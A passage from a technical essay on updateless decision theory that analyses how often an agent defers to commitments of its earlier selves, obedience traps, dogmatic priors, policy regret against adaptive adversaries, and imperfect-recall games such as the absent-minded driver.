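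The proof uses a theorem by Sarantopoulos about polynomials in general, so the same limit applies to a driver who simulates one decision several times. Three simulations gave a polynomial of degree 3 with a maximum slope of 1.5, below the limit of 9. If an environment responds only to one exact policy, d can be as large as the number of decision points. The limit then grows with the tree and offers little protection.

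### How often the agent defers to its first self

The limit on total influence leads directly to a limit on deferrals. The agent passes through a situation b′ with probability μ(b′), and at most once. The expected number of deferrals is therefore the sum of μ(b′) over all the situations in which the agent would defer. In each of them μ(b′) is less than m_∅(b′), by the definition of a deferral. Hence

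expected deferrals = Σ μ(b′) ≤ Σ m_∅(b′) ≤ 1,

where both sums run over the situations in which the agent would defer.

An agent in a strong locally affine environment thus defers to its first self at most once on average, even if it lives forever. It could still defer many times on some histories, but the chance of ten or more deferrals is at most 10 per cent, and of a hundred or more at most 1 per cent, since otherwise the average would exceed 1. If stakes can reach K times the present ones, the same argument limits the average to K, so a hitchhiker with K = 59 might defer 59 times on average.

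The number of deferrals depends on how influence is spread across histories. Suppose that after three observations there are eight equally likely histories, and the agent's actions in them have a total influence of 1 on the first observation. If the influence is 1/8 in every history, it never exceeds the history's probability, so the agent never defers. If it is 1/7 in seven histories and zero in the eighth, the agent defers in those seven, and the expected number of deferrals is 7/8. If it is all in one history, the agent defers only there, and the expected number is 1/8.

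The same calculation extends from the first self to any fixed, finite set F of early histories. We count a deferral to the group when the influences on the observations at each b in F, weighted by μ(b), add up to more than μ(b′). The expected number of deferrals is then at most the sum of μ(b) over F. If F consists of every history from the first k steps, that sum is k, because the probabilities at each step add up to 1. For example, the first ten steps of a binary tree contain 1,023 possible selves, but the agent expects to defer to them at most ten times in total.

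The limit constrains little if F keeps growing. An agent that counts all its past selves as early ones has k early selves after k steps, so the limit allows it to defer at every step. This need not be a problem. A traveller who is stranded every morning and gets a lift from a new driver who expects payment that evening may honour a commitment every day of her life, but each commitment is only a few hours old. She would be permanently locked in only if she kept deferring to her judgement from the first morning.

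### The long-run frequency condition

Appel also proposes a condition that would show that an agent outgrows its early selves. Let h be an infinite history and h_i its first i observations. The condition is that for every h, and for every fixed early history b,

lim sup (1/n) · Σ m_b(h_i)/μ(h_i) = 0 as n grows, with the sum taken from i = 0 to n.

The lim sup is the highest level to which the average keeps returning in the long run. Each ratio compares the influence of the agent's action with the probability of its situation at one step, and it is above 1 whenever the agent defers to b on the unweighted test. The average of the ratios is therefore at least the share of steps at which the agent defers, so if the average tends to 0, that share does too.

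An agent can satisfy the frequency condition and still defer infinitely often. Suppose an agent defers at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, with a ratio of 2 each time and a ratio of 0 at every other step. It defers 100 times in its first 10,000 steps (1 per cent) and 1,000 times in its first million (0.1 per cent), so the average ratio tends to 0. If the same pattern held on every history, total influence would be infinite, because the influences at each of those steps would add up to 2. An environment can therefore exceed the limit of 1 and still satisfy the frequency condition.

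Appel states the condition but does not prove that any procedure meets it. The contents page of Appel's sequence, *UDT1.01* (listed under Diffractor, 2024), places an algorithm in the eighth of ten posts but lists only the first five. Appel also mentions a weaker version, which requires the average to tend to 0 with probability 1 instead of on every history. This version follows from the limit on total influence in strong locally affine environments.

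To see why, add up all the ratios along a history and take the expected value under μ. The agent reaches b′ with probability μ(b′), and the ratio there is m_b(b′)/μ(b′). The two probabilities cancel:

E[Σ m_b(h_i)/μ(h_i)] = Σ μ(b′) · m_b(b′)/μ(b′) = Σ m_b(b′) ≤ 1.

The sums omit situations with a baseline probability of zero, which the agent never expects to enter. The ratios are non-negative and their sum has an expected value of at most 1, so the sum can be infinite only with probability 0. On every other history the sum is finite, so the average tends to 0 as n grows. The exceptions for each finite history b have probability 0, and because there are only countably many such b, all the exceptions together also have probability 0. So with μ-probability 1, the average tends to 0 for all early selves at once.

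This proves slightly more than the condition requires. If the ratios have a finite total, they must tend to 0, so from some point on the agent never defers to that early self on the unadjusted test. Higher stakes don't change this as long as K has a fixed upper limit, because a ratio that tends to 0 eventually falls below 1/K. But the proof doesn't give a date by which the deference must end.

The theory of algorithmic randomness describes the histories on which this can fail. *Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures* (Bienvenu, Gács and colleagues, 2011) defines a randomness test as a function that gives each infinite binary sequence a non-negative score, with an expected score of at most 1. An algorithm must be able to approximate the score from below, and a high score means that the test has detected a lot of regularity in the sequence. A sequence is random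 in Martin-Löf's sense if every such test gives it a finite score.

If an algorithm can compute μ and the influences, the sum of the ratios along a history is a test of this type. The sum has an expected value of at most 1, and its partial sums approach it from below, so the average ratio tends to 0 on every history that is random with respect to μ. An agent can keep deferring forever only on a history with a regularity that some algorithm could detect and that has probability 0 under the agent's own baseline distribution.

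Bienvenu and colleagues also measure a sequence's regularity, or departure from randomness, in bits. They show that a universal test exists, one whose score is at least as high as any other test's up to a constant factor, and they take the base-2 logarithm of that score. Each deferral adds more than 1 to the sum of the ratios, so a history with 1,000 deferrals departs from randomness by at least about 10 bits, minus a constant that depends on the environment. A run of deferrals is therefore a rough sign that μ describes the world poorly.

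### An agent that sees only zeros

The difference between "with probability 1" and "on every history" can be large in practice. Suppose that the agent expects each observation to be 0 or 1 with equal probability, like the tosses of a fair coin. A run of n zeros, written 0ⁿ, then has probability μ(0ⁿ) = 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose also that the agent's actions influence the first observation only if it has seen nothing but zeros, and that after n zeros the influence is

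m_∅(0ⁿ) = 1 / ((n + 1)(n + 2)).

These influences are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. Each equals 1/(n + 1) − 1/(n + 2), so the sum telescopes to 1 and the environment is strong. Taking action 0 at the empty history and action 1 after every run of zeros gives fair odds at the start, because the first observation is then 1 with probability 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/20 + … = 1/2. Every later observation can be an ordinary coin toss.

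| Zeros seen (n) | Probability of getting here | Influence on the first observation | Influence ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/30 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1/42 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 1/64 | 1/56 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1/132 | 7.8 |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | 1/462 | 2,270 |

The influence first exceeds the probability after the sixth zero, and the gap keeps widening because the probability halves at every step while the influence falls much more slowly. An agent that sees only zeros therefore defers at every step from then on. It knows that the first observation was 0, but it still chooses its actions for their effect on the chance that the first observation would be 1.

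All the limits above hold in this example. Under μ, the expected number of deferrals is

1/64 + 1/128 + 1/256 + … = 1/32,

and the probability of seeing zeros for ever is 0. Before it observed anything, the agent would have been right, by its own beliefs, to dismiss the danger of permanent deferral. But if it is in fact connected to a device that can only produce zeros, permanent deferral is certain. The agent can't escape by noticing how long the run has become, because each further zero makes its situation less probable under the prior and so strengthens the case for deferring.

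### How much a sound prior helps

The agent in this example gave no weight at all to a device that produces only zeros. Suppose instead that the baseline distribution μ is a mixture that gives weight w to the true distribution ν, where ν gives the actual probability of each history when the agent follows its baseline policy. Then μ(b) is at least w · ν(b) for every history b, so ν(b) is at most μ(b)/w. The true expected number of deferrals to the first self is therefore

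Σ ν(b′) ≤ (1/w) · Σ μ(b′) ≤ 1/w,

where the sums again run over the situations in which the agent would defer. An agent that gave the truth a weight of 1 per cent can expect at most 100 deferrals. The same step applies to the sum of the ratios, whose true expected value is also at most 1/w. The average ratio then tends to 0 with probability 1 under the true distribution, and not only under the agent's own.

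Suppose the agent that sees only zeros gives probability 0.001 to a device that always produces zeros and that nothing it does can influence, and 0.999 to the coin-toss environment. The probability of the first observation is a weighted average over the two possibilities, so it remains affine, and every influence is multiplied by 0.999. The probability of seeing n zeros is now 0.001 + 0.999 × 2⁻ⁿ, which never falls below 0.001, while the influence continues to fall. The agent defers after each zero from the sixth to the thirtieth, 25 times in all, and never defers again.

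With a weight of one in a million, it would defer 993 times. With a weight of 1 per cent, it would never defer, because the probability of its situation would always exceed the influence. These figures are far below 1/w because much of the total influence falls on the first few steps, where that influence is too small relative to the probability to cause a deferral.

With a less convenient pattern of influence, the agent defers almost as many times as the limit of 1,000 allows. If the weight stays at 0.001 but the total influence of 0.999 is spread evenly over 998 steps, beginning after the twentieth zero, each action has an influence of about 0.001001. This is just above the probability of the agent's situation, so the agent defers at all 998 steps.

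## Environments in which early commitments never fade

The limit on deferrals in the previous section holds because the influences on any one observation add up to at most 1. If the total can be much larger, an agent may defer to its first self at almost every step.

### The obedience trap

Suppose that Omega writes a list of required actions, one for each of the agent's N decision points. Before the first observation, it simulates the agent once in every one of those situations. If the agent complies each time, the first observation is 1, which brings a large reward. Otherwise the first observation is 0. If the agent's policy complies with probability q_i in situation i, the chance of the reward is

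P = q₁ · q₂ · … · q_N.

The influence of one action is the slope of P with respect to that action's q. This slope is the product of all the other compliance probabilities. For an agent that expects to comply everywhere, the product is 1, so a single breach would cut the chance of the reward from 1 to 0. The N influences therefore total N. In the ten-step tree, which has 1,023 decision points, the total is 1,023 times what a strong locally affine environment allows.

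To rule this out, Appel proposes a no-traps condition that the influences on any one observation must add up to at most 1. A linearised trap still violates this condition. At full compliance, the tangent is 1 minus the sum of the breach probabilities, so a policy with two certain breaches gets a "probability" of −1. The linearised trap is therefore locally affine but not strong.

The trap can control an agent even if the agent thinks the trap is very unlikely. Suppose the prior probability of Omega's list is 1 per cent. If there is no list, the first observation is a fair coin toss, and every later observation is a coin toss either way. For an agent that expects to comply, each action has an influence of 0.01 on the first observation, however late the action comes. The probability of the agent's situation halves with each toss. After seven observations it is about 0.008, which is below 0.01,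 and from then on the agent defers at every step, on every history. It defers 3 times in a life of ten steps and 93 times in a life of a hundred. A lower prior probability only delays the deferrals, which begin after the twentieth observation if that probability is one in a million.

### Why evidence does not release the agent

Suppose the first observation is 0. If the list existed, an agent that complies everywhere would have seen a 1, so the 0 proves that there is no list. An updating agent would stop following the list at once. An updateless agent still gives the list its prior weight of 1 per cent, because it chooses for all branches together. In one of those branches the list exists, and Omega is simulating what the agent would do after seeing a 0. Appel calls the agent's belief unfalsifiable, because the agent can explain any observation by supposing that it is in a counterfactual.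 Appel thinks such beliefs should be able to make only bounded demands, and the no-traps condition sets the bound.

A sound prior also helps less here than it did before. The agent that sees only zeros, and gives a probability of 0.001 to a device that can produce only zeros, stopped deferring because its influence kept shrinking while the probability of its situation never fell below 0.001. In the trap, influence stays at the prior probability of the list. If that is 0.01, the agent defers forever, and if it is 0.0001, the agent never defers on the unadjusted test. Higher stakes lower the threshold. If the reward is worth 59 times as much as each present choice, the agent will defer to the list even if the list's prior probability is only one fiftieth of the device's.

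Agents that do update can get stuck in a similar way. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, an idealised learner that starts with some belief in every computable environment and revises its beliefs after each observation. They take an arbitrary computable policy and construct a "dogmatic prior", which puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. While the agent complies, this environment and the rest of the prior predict the same observations, so no observation can lower its probability.

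The construction works for any small number ε. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, an agent that has always complied gives the punishing environment a probability of 1/1.05, or about 95 per cent, however long it has been running. Its expected reward from deviating is then at most 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048. The agent complies for as long as it expects a future reward above 0.05 from doing so. Leike and Hutter conclude that it will deviate only when it already expects very little reward from complying.

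AIXI could escape by accident. If it once deviated and then received any reward at all, it would know that the punishing environment was not the real one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) accordingly notes that better exploration can ease the problem, and gives the example of Thompson sampling. In this method, the agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real. With the numbers above, it would draw something other than the punishing environment about once in 21 attempts. (If the punishment is real, of course, this is a costly way to find out.)

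An updateless agent treats the outcome of such an experiment like any other observation, so the outcome does not change the weight of the list. A habit of experimenting can still weaken the obedience trap, because it changes what the agent expects of itself.

### An agent that expects to slip

If the agent expects to comply with the same probability q at each of N decision points, each action has influence q^(N−1) and the total is N · q^(N−1). The table gives the results for N = 1,023.

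| Expected compliance at each point | Influence of each action | Total influence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1,023 |
| 99.9% | 0.36 | 368 |
| 99.5% | 0.006 | 6.1 |
| 99% | 0.000035 | 0.04 |

An agent that complies 99.9 per cent of the time expects about one breach in its whole policy and has a 36 per cent chance of none, so each act of obedience protects a reward it may well get. At 99 per cent, it expects about ten breaches, so the reward is almost certainly lost already and obeying once more will not bring it back. Total influence falls below 1 when expected compliance is below about 99.3 per cent.

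An agent's expectation about whether it will obey can be self-fulfilling. An agent that expects to obey finds that every act of obedience matters, so it obeys, while one that expects to slip finds obedience pointless and disobeys. The influence measure correctly describes small changes from each baseline, but it does not show which baseline is better.

Both agents can be wrong by their own priors. Suppose that the reward is worth $1 million, the list has a prior probability of 1 per cent, and each act of compliance costs $1. Full compliance then has an expected reward of $10,000, so it is worthwhile in a life of 100 steps, where it costs $100, but not in a life of 100,000 steps, where it costs $100,000. An agent that starts from full compliance and considers one action at a time will obey in both lives, because a breach saves at most $1 and loses $10,000 in expected reward. An agent that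 starts from 99 per cent compliance will disobey in both. UDT1.1 compares whole policies, so it obeys in the short life and disobeys in the long one.

A fixed error rate limits total influence, however long the list is. At 99 per cent compliance, the total peaks at about 37, when the list covers about 100 situations, and then falls towards zero as the list grows. If the agent is certain to disobey in even one situation, its actions in all the others have no influence. But if the policy complies with probability 0.999 and the agent happens to slip, the other influences don't change, because Omega's simulations still depend on that probability.

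Random errors do the same damage to arrangements the agent would want to keep. If a partner offers a valuable deal only to someone who would honour all of 1,023 promises, an agent with a 1 per cent error rate has almost no reason to honour any of them.

### Predictors that combine only a few situations

Omega has to combine all N situations to set the trap, but most predictors would consider far fewer. A bank deciding on a loan might ask how the borrower would act if she kept her job, lost it or inherited money. If a predictor combines at most d situations to determine an observation, the probability of that observation is a polynomial of degree at most d in the policy's action probabilities.

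The limit of d² from the previous section then applies to the total influence, and so to the expected number of deferrals to the first self. For the bank that considers three situations, the limit is nine, even if the borrower lives for ever. The result also holds with many predictors, because a prior that spreads its weight over a million of them, each combining at most three situations, still produces a polynomial of degree 3.

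The theorem of Sarantopoulos that Filmus and colleagues use for this limit has a second half, which is stronger for agents that are unsure what they will do. It generalises an inequality of Bernstein's on the slopes of polynomials in one variable. Let r be the largest value of |2π(b′) − 1| over all the situations, so that r is 0 if every action has a probability of one half and 1 if any action is certain. The total influence is then at most

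d / √(1 − r²).

If every action has a baseline probability of one half, the limit is d, which is 10 when d = 10. For the same d, the limit is about 17 if all the probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and about 50 if they lie between 0.01 and 0.99. Closer to certainty, the formula gives more than 100, and the limit is d², or 100, instead. An obedience trap with ten situations has a total of 10 at full compliance and about 0.02 when every action has a probability of one half, well within these limits.

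Averaging influence over all deterministic policies, as Bačkurs and Bavarian do, can give a different total from measuring it at the baseline of one half. Suppose Omega gives a reward only if the agent would comply in an even number of d situations. Switching any one action always changes whether that number is even, so each action has an average influence of 1 and the total is d. At the baseline of one half, however, the slopes are all zero, because half the switches raise the chance of the reward and half lower it. The average total is never smaller than the total at one half, because it ignores the direction of each change, so opposite changes don't cancel.

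Bačkurs and Bavarian thought the average total was probably at most proportional to d, but did not prove it. Filmus and colleagues conjecture that it is at most d, a limit the even-number example would reach. They prove that when d is large, the average total is at most about 0.16d for monotone functions, in which more compliance never lowers the probability. The obedience trap is monotone, as are many arrangements that reward reliability. In a monotone environment, all the changes have the same direction, so this smaller limit also applies to the influence measure at the baseline of one half.

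### Commitments renewed every day

The traveller who meets a new driver every morning can honour commitments all her life even if total influence is limited. Suppose that each driver stops with exactly the probability that she would pay him that evening. Let b be the history of lifts up to a given morning, with 1 for a lift and 0 for none. If she gets a lift, her history becomes b1, and that is where she decides whether to pay. The environment is

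e(b, π) = π(b1).

The action at b1 has an influence of 1 on the observation after b, and no other action influences it. The total influence on each observation is 1, so the environment is strong and meets the no-traps condition.

She never stops deferring to her self of that morning. The weighted influence of paying is μ(b) · 1, which is always at least as large as the probability of her present situation, μ(b) · π(b1). For example, if she expects to pay with probability 0.9, she has a probability of 0.35 of getting lifts on all of the first ten days. The weighted influence of her tenth payment is 0.39, which is larger, so she defers. The ratio between the two is 1/0.9 on every later day as well. If she is certain to pay, the two quantities are equal and her choice depends on the stakes. Giving the payment a cost would require a further observation each evening to record that she has less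 money, but this does not change her influence on the drivers. If a lift is worth $100 and costs $10, she gains $90 a day by paying, while a traveller who dropped every promise by evening would walk every day.

Her first self's commitments bind her for only one step. The first driver considers only what she would do on the first evening, so nothing she does on later evenings influences the first observation. The same is true of every other morning. For any fixed history b, the sum in Appel's long-run frequency condition has at most one nonzero term, 1/μ(b1), so the average tends to 0. This holds on every history she can reach under her baseline, including those of probability 0, which the general proof for strong locally affine environments could not cover.

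The delay between making a promise and keeping it determines how out of date her judgement can be. If the drivers let her pay a year later, she would always act on year-old judgements, but her first self would still stop influencing her after a year. The trap returns if each driver also insists that she pay every driver who comes after him. The first driver's prediction is then a product over all her later evenings, and his demands apply to every one of them.

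### Adversaries that remember

Researchers in online learning have found a similar divide between influences that end and influences that last. They study a learner that chooses an action in each of T rounds and suffers a loss between 0 and 1, set by an adversary who may react to the learner's earlier actions. Their results show what kinds of limit on influence let an agent recover from a bad start. The results do not prove anything about updateless agents, because influence here runs forward in time, from an early action to later losses, whereas in the obedience trap it runs backward, from later actions to an early observation.

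The usual measure of success is regret, which compares the learner's total loss with that of the best single action while holding the adversary's behaviour fixed. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that this makes little sense when the adversary reacts, because different actions would have produced different reactions. They define policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with the loss it would have suffered if it had played the best single action from the start and the adversary had reacted to that. A learner succeeds in the long run if its policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, because its average regret per round then tends to zero.

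Their first theorem is that no learner can guarantee this against an adversary with unlimited memory. If the learner plays some action in the first round with positive probability p, the adversary can impose a loss of 1 in every later round when the learner began with that action, and no loss otherwise. The learner then loses about pT on average, while any other constant action would have lost nothing. Ordinary regret is zero throughout, because changing actions after the first round would have made no difference.

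*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) uses the same construction with whole policies in place of single actions. The learner could have earned more only by choosing a different policy in the first episode, when it knew nothing about the game.

If the adversary remembers only the last m actions, the learner can recover. In Arora and colleagues' method, the learner plays each action for a batch of consecutive rounds and treats the average loss over the batch as a single result. Only the first m rounds of a batch can reflect the learner's earlier actions, so the losses in a long batch mostly reflect how the adversary responds to a learner who always plays that action. When the learner chooses among a fixed number of actions and sees only its own losses, its policy regret grows no faster than (m + 1) · T^(2/3). With two actions, a memory of one round and a million rounds,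 the batches are about 47 rounds long and the policy regret is at most about 43,000, plus smaller terms, or roughly 4 per cent of the largest possible loss.

Arora and colleagues relate this to work by Ryabko and Hutter, who showed that a learner can eventually do well in environments that allow rapid recovery from mistakes. Limited memory has the same effect, because a mistake stops mattering after m rounds.

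The 2012 paper left open whether a better method could achieve regret of a lower order than T^(2/3). Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, showed that in general none could, under slightly looser assumptions about the range of losses. In one of their examples, the losses of two actions wander at random, but one action is always better by T^(−1/3). A learner that sees only its own losses has to switch between the actions to find out which is better, and each switch adds 1 to its loss. Over a million rounds, the difference between the actions is 0.01 per round, and the learner needs around 10,000 switches to detect it. If it makes far fewer, it loses a similar amount by playing the worse action. They also proved that an adversary with a memory of two actions can force regret of this order even if the learner sees the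 losses of all the actions.

A learner can learn faster when the adversary follows a fixed rule that gives similar responses to similar policies. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, studies a series of games against such an opponent, whose response depends on the learner's last m policies. Policy regret then grows roughly like √T over T games. Ignoring constants, which can be large, this is about 1,000 for a million games instead of 10,000. Arora extends the result to opponents whose memory fades geometrically but never disappears entirely.

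Kumar, Dean and Kleinberg (2022) also study fading memory in *Online Convex Optimization with Unbounded Memory*. To measure an environment's effective memory, they take the strength with which a decision made k rounds ago still affects the present, multiply it by k, and sum over all k. If the strength falls by 10 per cent a round, the effective memory is 90; at 1 per cent, it is 9,900. As long as the sum is finite, the learner can keep its policy regret to the order of the square root of the product of effective memory and T, the number of rounds. They prove that no method does better in the worst case.

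Effective memory resembles a total of past decisions' influences, with extra weight on the oldest. *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (2026) points out cases where this measure stops being useful. If the environment keeps the last m decisions at full strength and drops older ones, the guarantee over T rounds grows like m√T. With a million rounds and a memory of 1,000, that is as large as T, so it guarantees nothing. If every past decision keeps its full strength, the effective memory is infinite.

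The no-traps condition limits how large influences are, but not how long they last. Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, make an assumption of this kind about adversaries. The adversary may remember everything, but the learner's entire past can change the average loss in round t by at most ε_t, and the ε_t over any n consecutive rounds must sum to at most a constant times √n. Replaying a T-round game with a different action from the start would then change that action's total loss by at most a constant times √T, so a learner with low ordinary regret also has low policy regret.

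Their total can grow without limit as long as its average per round tends to zero, just as Appel's frequency condition allows infinite total influence. Hu and colleagues also note that neither type of assumption implies the other. An adversary who penalises every switch remembers only one action but may react strongly each time, like the drivers who base their decision entirely on the same evening.

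## When the right action depends on the rest of the policy

The best action can depend on the rest of the policy even in a strong locally affine environment, which contains no traps. An action's influence on each observation doesn't depend on what the agent does elsewhere, but the action's value can, because effects on two observations along the same path multiply. UDT1.0, which chooses actions one at a time, may therefore miss the best policy.

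Appel's Surprise Game shows the same thing with a single decision. The agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster for resources. Fighting yields 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is ready. If the agent's policy is to fight with probability p, the monster is ready with probability p.

Each step is affine. The agent enters a fight with probability p, and once in a fight it wins with probability 1 − p. The total influence on each of these observations is 1, so the environment is strong and contains no trap. But the agent both enters and wins with probability p(1 − p), so its expected utility is

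0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p².

The slope is 0.5 − 2p, which is zero at p = 1/4. An agent that fights a quarter of the time averages 0.5625. One that never fights gets 0.5, and one that always fights gets 0 because the monster is always ready.

The slope combines two effects. Fighting slightly more often replaces the safe 0.5 with a fight worth 1 − p on average, a gain of 0.5 − p. It also makes the monster readier for every fight, which subtracts p from the slope. An agent that noticed only the first effect would favour fighting more often until p reached 1/2, where a fight is worth the same as the safe reward and the agent's average is back to 0.5.

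Appel finds a similar dependence in more familiar problems. An opportunity that is hard to exploit is worth pursuing only if the agent is likely to exploit it when the time comes. Even whether the hitchhiker should pay depends on how she would fare if the driver left her behind. She has less to gain from a lift if she is confident that she would survive and become king of a desert tribe.

### A forecast that confirms itself

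UDT1.0 relies on a forecast of what the agent does in other situations, and this forecast can preserve an early commitment even when the commitment does not influence early observations.

Suppose an agent faces two situations and chooses A or B in each. It gets 1 if it chooses A in both, 2 if it chooses B in both, and 0 otherwise. If it expects to choose B in the other situation with probability q, then choosing B in this one has an expected value of 2q, and choosing A has an expected value of 1 − q. B is better only when q is above 1/3. As in the two-button problem, an agent that expects to make the worse choice, which is A in this case, does make it, and so its forecast is correct.

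The agent may have come to expect A by mistake. For example, it may have miscalculated the payoff for two Bs as 0.5, settled on A, and later found the error. Correcting the payoff doesn't change its choice, because B is worth nothing in this situation as long as the agent is sure that it will choose A in the other. If both situations come after the first observation and neither action influences that observation, comparing influence with probability will show no deferral to the first self, even though the agent keeps following a plan that it now knows is inferior.

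A larger prize helps only if the agent has some doubt about its own conduct. If two Bs pay 99, the agent switches once q exceeds 1 per cent, but if q is zero, no prize is large enough to make it switch. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, use a game of this kind to show that a policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one even when changing the action in any single situation would not improve it.

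The agent would avoid this problem if it assumed that its choice in one situation determined its choice in the other. That assumption is reasonable when the situations look identical. Here the agent can tell them apart, so it could choose differently in each and has to predict whether it will.

UDT1.1 would pick B in both situations, but only through the global search over policies that is infeasible in larger problems.

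### Small steps, or one large one

Appel suggests two substitutes that take less computation. Both start from a baseline policy and calculate how expected utility would change if the agent took each action slightly more often.

One substitute is repeated gradient ascent. The agent moves its policy a little in the direction that raises expected utility, recalculates the slopes at the new policy, and repeats. In the Surprise Game, if each step changes p by a tenth of the slope, an agent that starts at p = 0.5 moves to 0.45, then 0.41, and reaches about 0.253 after twenty steps. It approaches the best policy without comparing complete policies.

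In the two-situation problem, the result depends on the starting point. If the agent chooses B with probability q in one situation, the slope for B in the other is 3q − 1. An agent that starts with a 0.3 probability of choosing B in both situations therefore ends up at A, while one that starts at 0.4 ends up at B.

Appel expects gradient ascent to do well in practice because the space of policies has many dimensions. The usual reasoning is that an ascent gets stuck only where every direction leads down, and with thousands of directions at least one will probably lead up. This is plausible but not a proof, because extra dimensions help only if they provide a way around whatever blocks the ascent. For example, a thousand independent copies of the two-situation problem have 2,000 dimensions, but an ascent that starts at 0.3 everywhere still ends at A in every copy.

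The other substitute looks much cruder. The agent calculates the slopes once and then plays the favoured action with certainty. In the Surprise Game, it fights if it forecasts a probability of fighting below 1/4, and plays safe if the forecast is above 1/4. If its forecast stayed at 0.2, it would fight every time, the monster would always be ready, and the agent would get the worst possible result.

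Appel defends the method by arguing that an accurate forecast could not stay at 0.2. If the agent kept fighting, it would notice and raise its forecast. Once the forecast passed 1/4, the agent would start playing safe and the forecast would fall again. Suppose the forecasts come from a logical inductor, a program that learns to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what the agent will do. Appel says its forecasts should then hover around 1/4, below it about a quarter of the time and above it otherwise. The agent would therefore fight in about a quarter of its games without using random numbers.

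To average 9/16, the agent must be unpredictable as well as fight at the right frequency, so that the monster can do no better than to be ready a quarter of the time. Suppose the agent's forecast is the share of past games in which it fought, starting at zero, and that it plays safe when the forecast is exactly 1/4. It then fights in games 1, 6, 10, 14 and every fourth game after that, so its frequency tends to 1/4 as intended. But a monster that spots the pattern will be ready for every fight, and the agent's long-run average will then be 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, less than it would get by never fighting.

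If an agent predicts itself accurately, so that its forecasts equal its true action probabilities, and it plays only actions with the highest slope, then every action its policy uses has a slope at least as high as any alternative's. In the Surprise Game, only p = 1/4 meets this condition. In the two-situation problem, three policies meet it: always A, always B, and choosing B with probability 1/3 in each situation, which is worth only 2/3. Self-prediction can correct a mistake in the Surprise Game, because expecting to fight makes fighting less attractive, but it can preserve one in the two-situation problem, because expecting A makes A more attractive.

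Appel argues that the method should reach local optima if the agent's beliefs are well behaved, but does not prove this for any particular way of forming beliefs. It may not be enough for the agent to predict its own actions accurately. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that chooses between 5 and 10 and would receive a large reward if it were predicted to take the 5. The agent converges to taking the 10 almost every time and misses the reward. It correctly predicts that it will take the 10, but it also needs to know how its policy influences the prediction that determines the reward. Appel's slopes would include that influence if the agent had estimated it properly, but an agent that hardly ever takes the 5 has few chances to estimate it.

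### The absent-minded driver

Game theorists study a closely related problem in games of imperfect recall, in which a player forgets something it once knew. The situations that a player cannot tell apart form an information set, and the player must use the same action probabilities in all of them. Suppose the monster simulates the agent once and gets ready if the simulated agent fights. An agent that cannot tell the simulation from reality fights with probability p in both, so its expected utility is again 0.5 + 0.5p − p².

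The best-known example is the absent-minded driver, from a 1997 paper by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. A driver gets home, which is worth 4 to him, only by taking the second exit from a motorway. The first exit is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he comes to one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. If he continues with probability c at each exit, his expected payoff is

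4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c².

His expected payoff is highest at c = 2/3, where it is 4/3. He would get 0 by always exiting and 1 by always continuing, so he does best to randomise.

Whether he still wants to follow this plan when he reaches an exit depends on his beliefs as well as his decision theory. He reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. If he forms his beliefs by counting these visits, he assigns probability 0.6 to being at the first exit and 0.4 to being at the second.

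If the driver follows causal decision theory, he evaluates only his present action and assumes that he follows the plan at the other exit. A driver who passes the first exit can expect a payoff of 2 from following the plan at the second. Continuing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, and exiting is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

If he follows evidential decision theory, he assumes that whatever probability he picks now applies at both exits. With the same beliefs, he then wants to continue with probability 1/3, a policy worth only 1 at the outset. His earlier self would want to stop him, so he is dynamically inconsistent. He can avoid this by weighting each complete route by its prior probability, regardless of how many exits it passes. Since every route includes the first exit, he then repeats the original calculation and gets 2/3.

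In their 2023 work on single-player games, Tewolde and colleagues pair causal decision theory with counting visits, and evidential decision theory with weighting routes. They show that with either pairing, a player following an optimal plan never has a reason to leave it.

If the driver could remember whether he had passed an exit, he would take the second one every time and get 4, three times what he gets without that memory. In the Surprise Game, an agent that could recognise the simulation would play safe there, fight in reality, and get 1 instead of 9/16. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) study this gain in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* and find that it can be unlimited in general. They also relate it to the role of chance in the game and to how many times in a row a player can enter the same information set.

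### What a local search can find

In 2023 Tewolde and colleagues also proved that the policies a causal player would not want to leave are exactly the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) points of prior expected utility. At a KKT point, every action the policy uses has the highest slope in its information set. Accurate self-prediction guaranteed the same condition for Appel's second method.

The best policy is always a KKT point, but a KKT point may be far from the best policy and may not even be a local optimum. In one version of the driver's problem, from Tewolde and colleagues (2024), the driver is rewarded only for passing two exits and taking the third. His expected payoff is 6c²(1 − c), where c is his probability of continuing at each exit. If c = 0, he takes the first exit and gets nothing. Passing that exit just once would not help, because he would then take the second and still get nothing.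 The slope at c = 0 is also zero, so gradient ascent stays there, even though c = 2/3 would give an expected payoff of 8/9.

This driver's policy is easy to change. If he thinks there is any chance that he will continue, the slope is positive and leads him to raise his probability of continuing to 2/3. The policy of the agent that keeps choosing A is harder to change, because A remains the better choice until the agent's forecast of B exceeds 1/3. Evidential reasoning lets a player change its action throughout one information set. This solves the driver's problem but doesn't help the agent, whose two situations are separate information sets.

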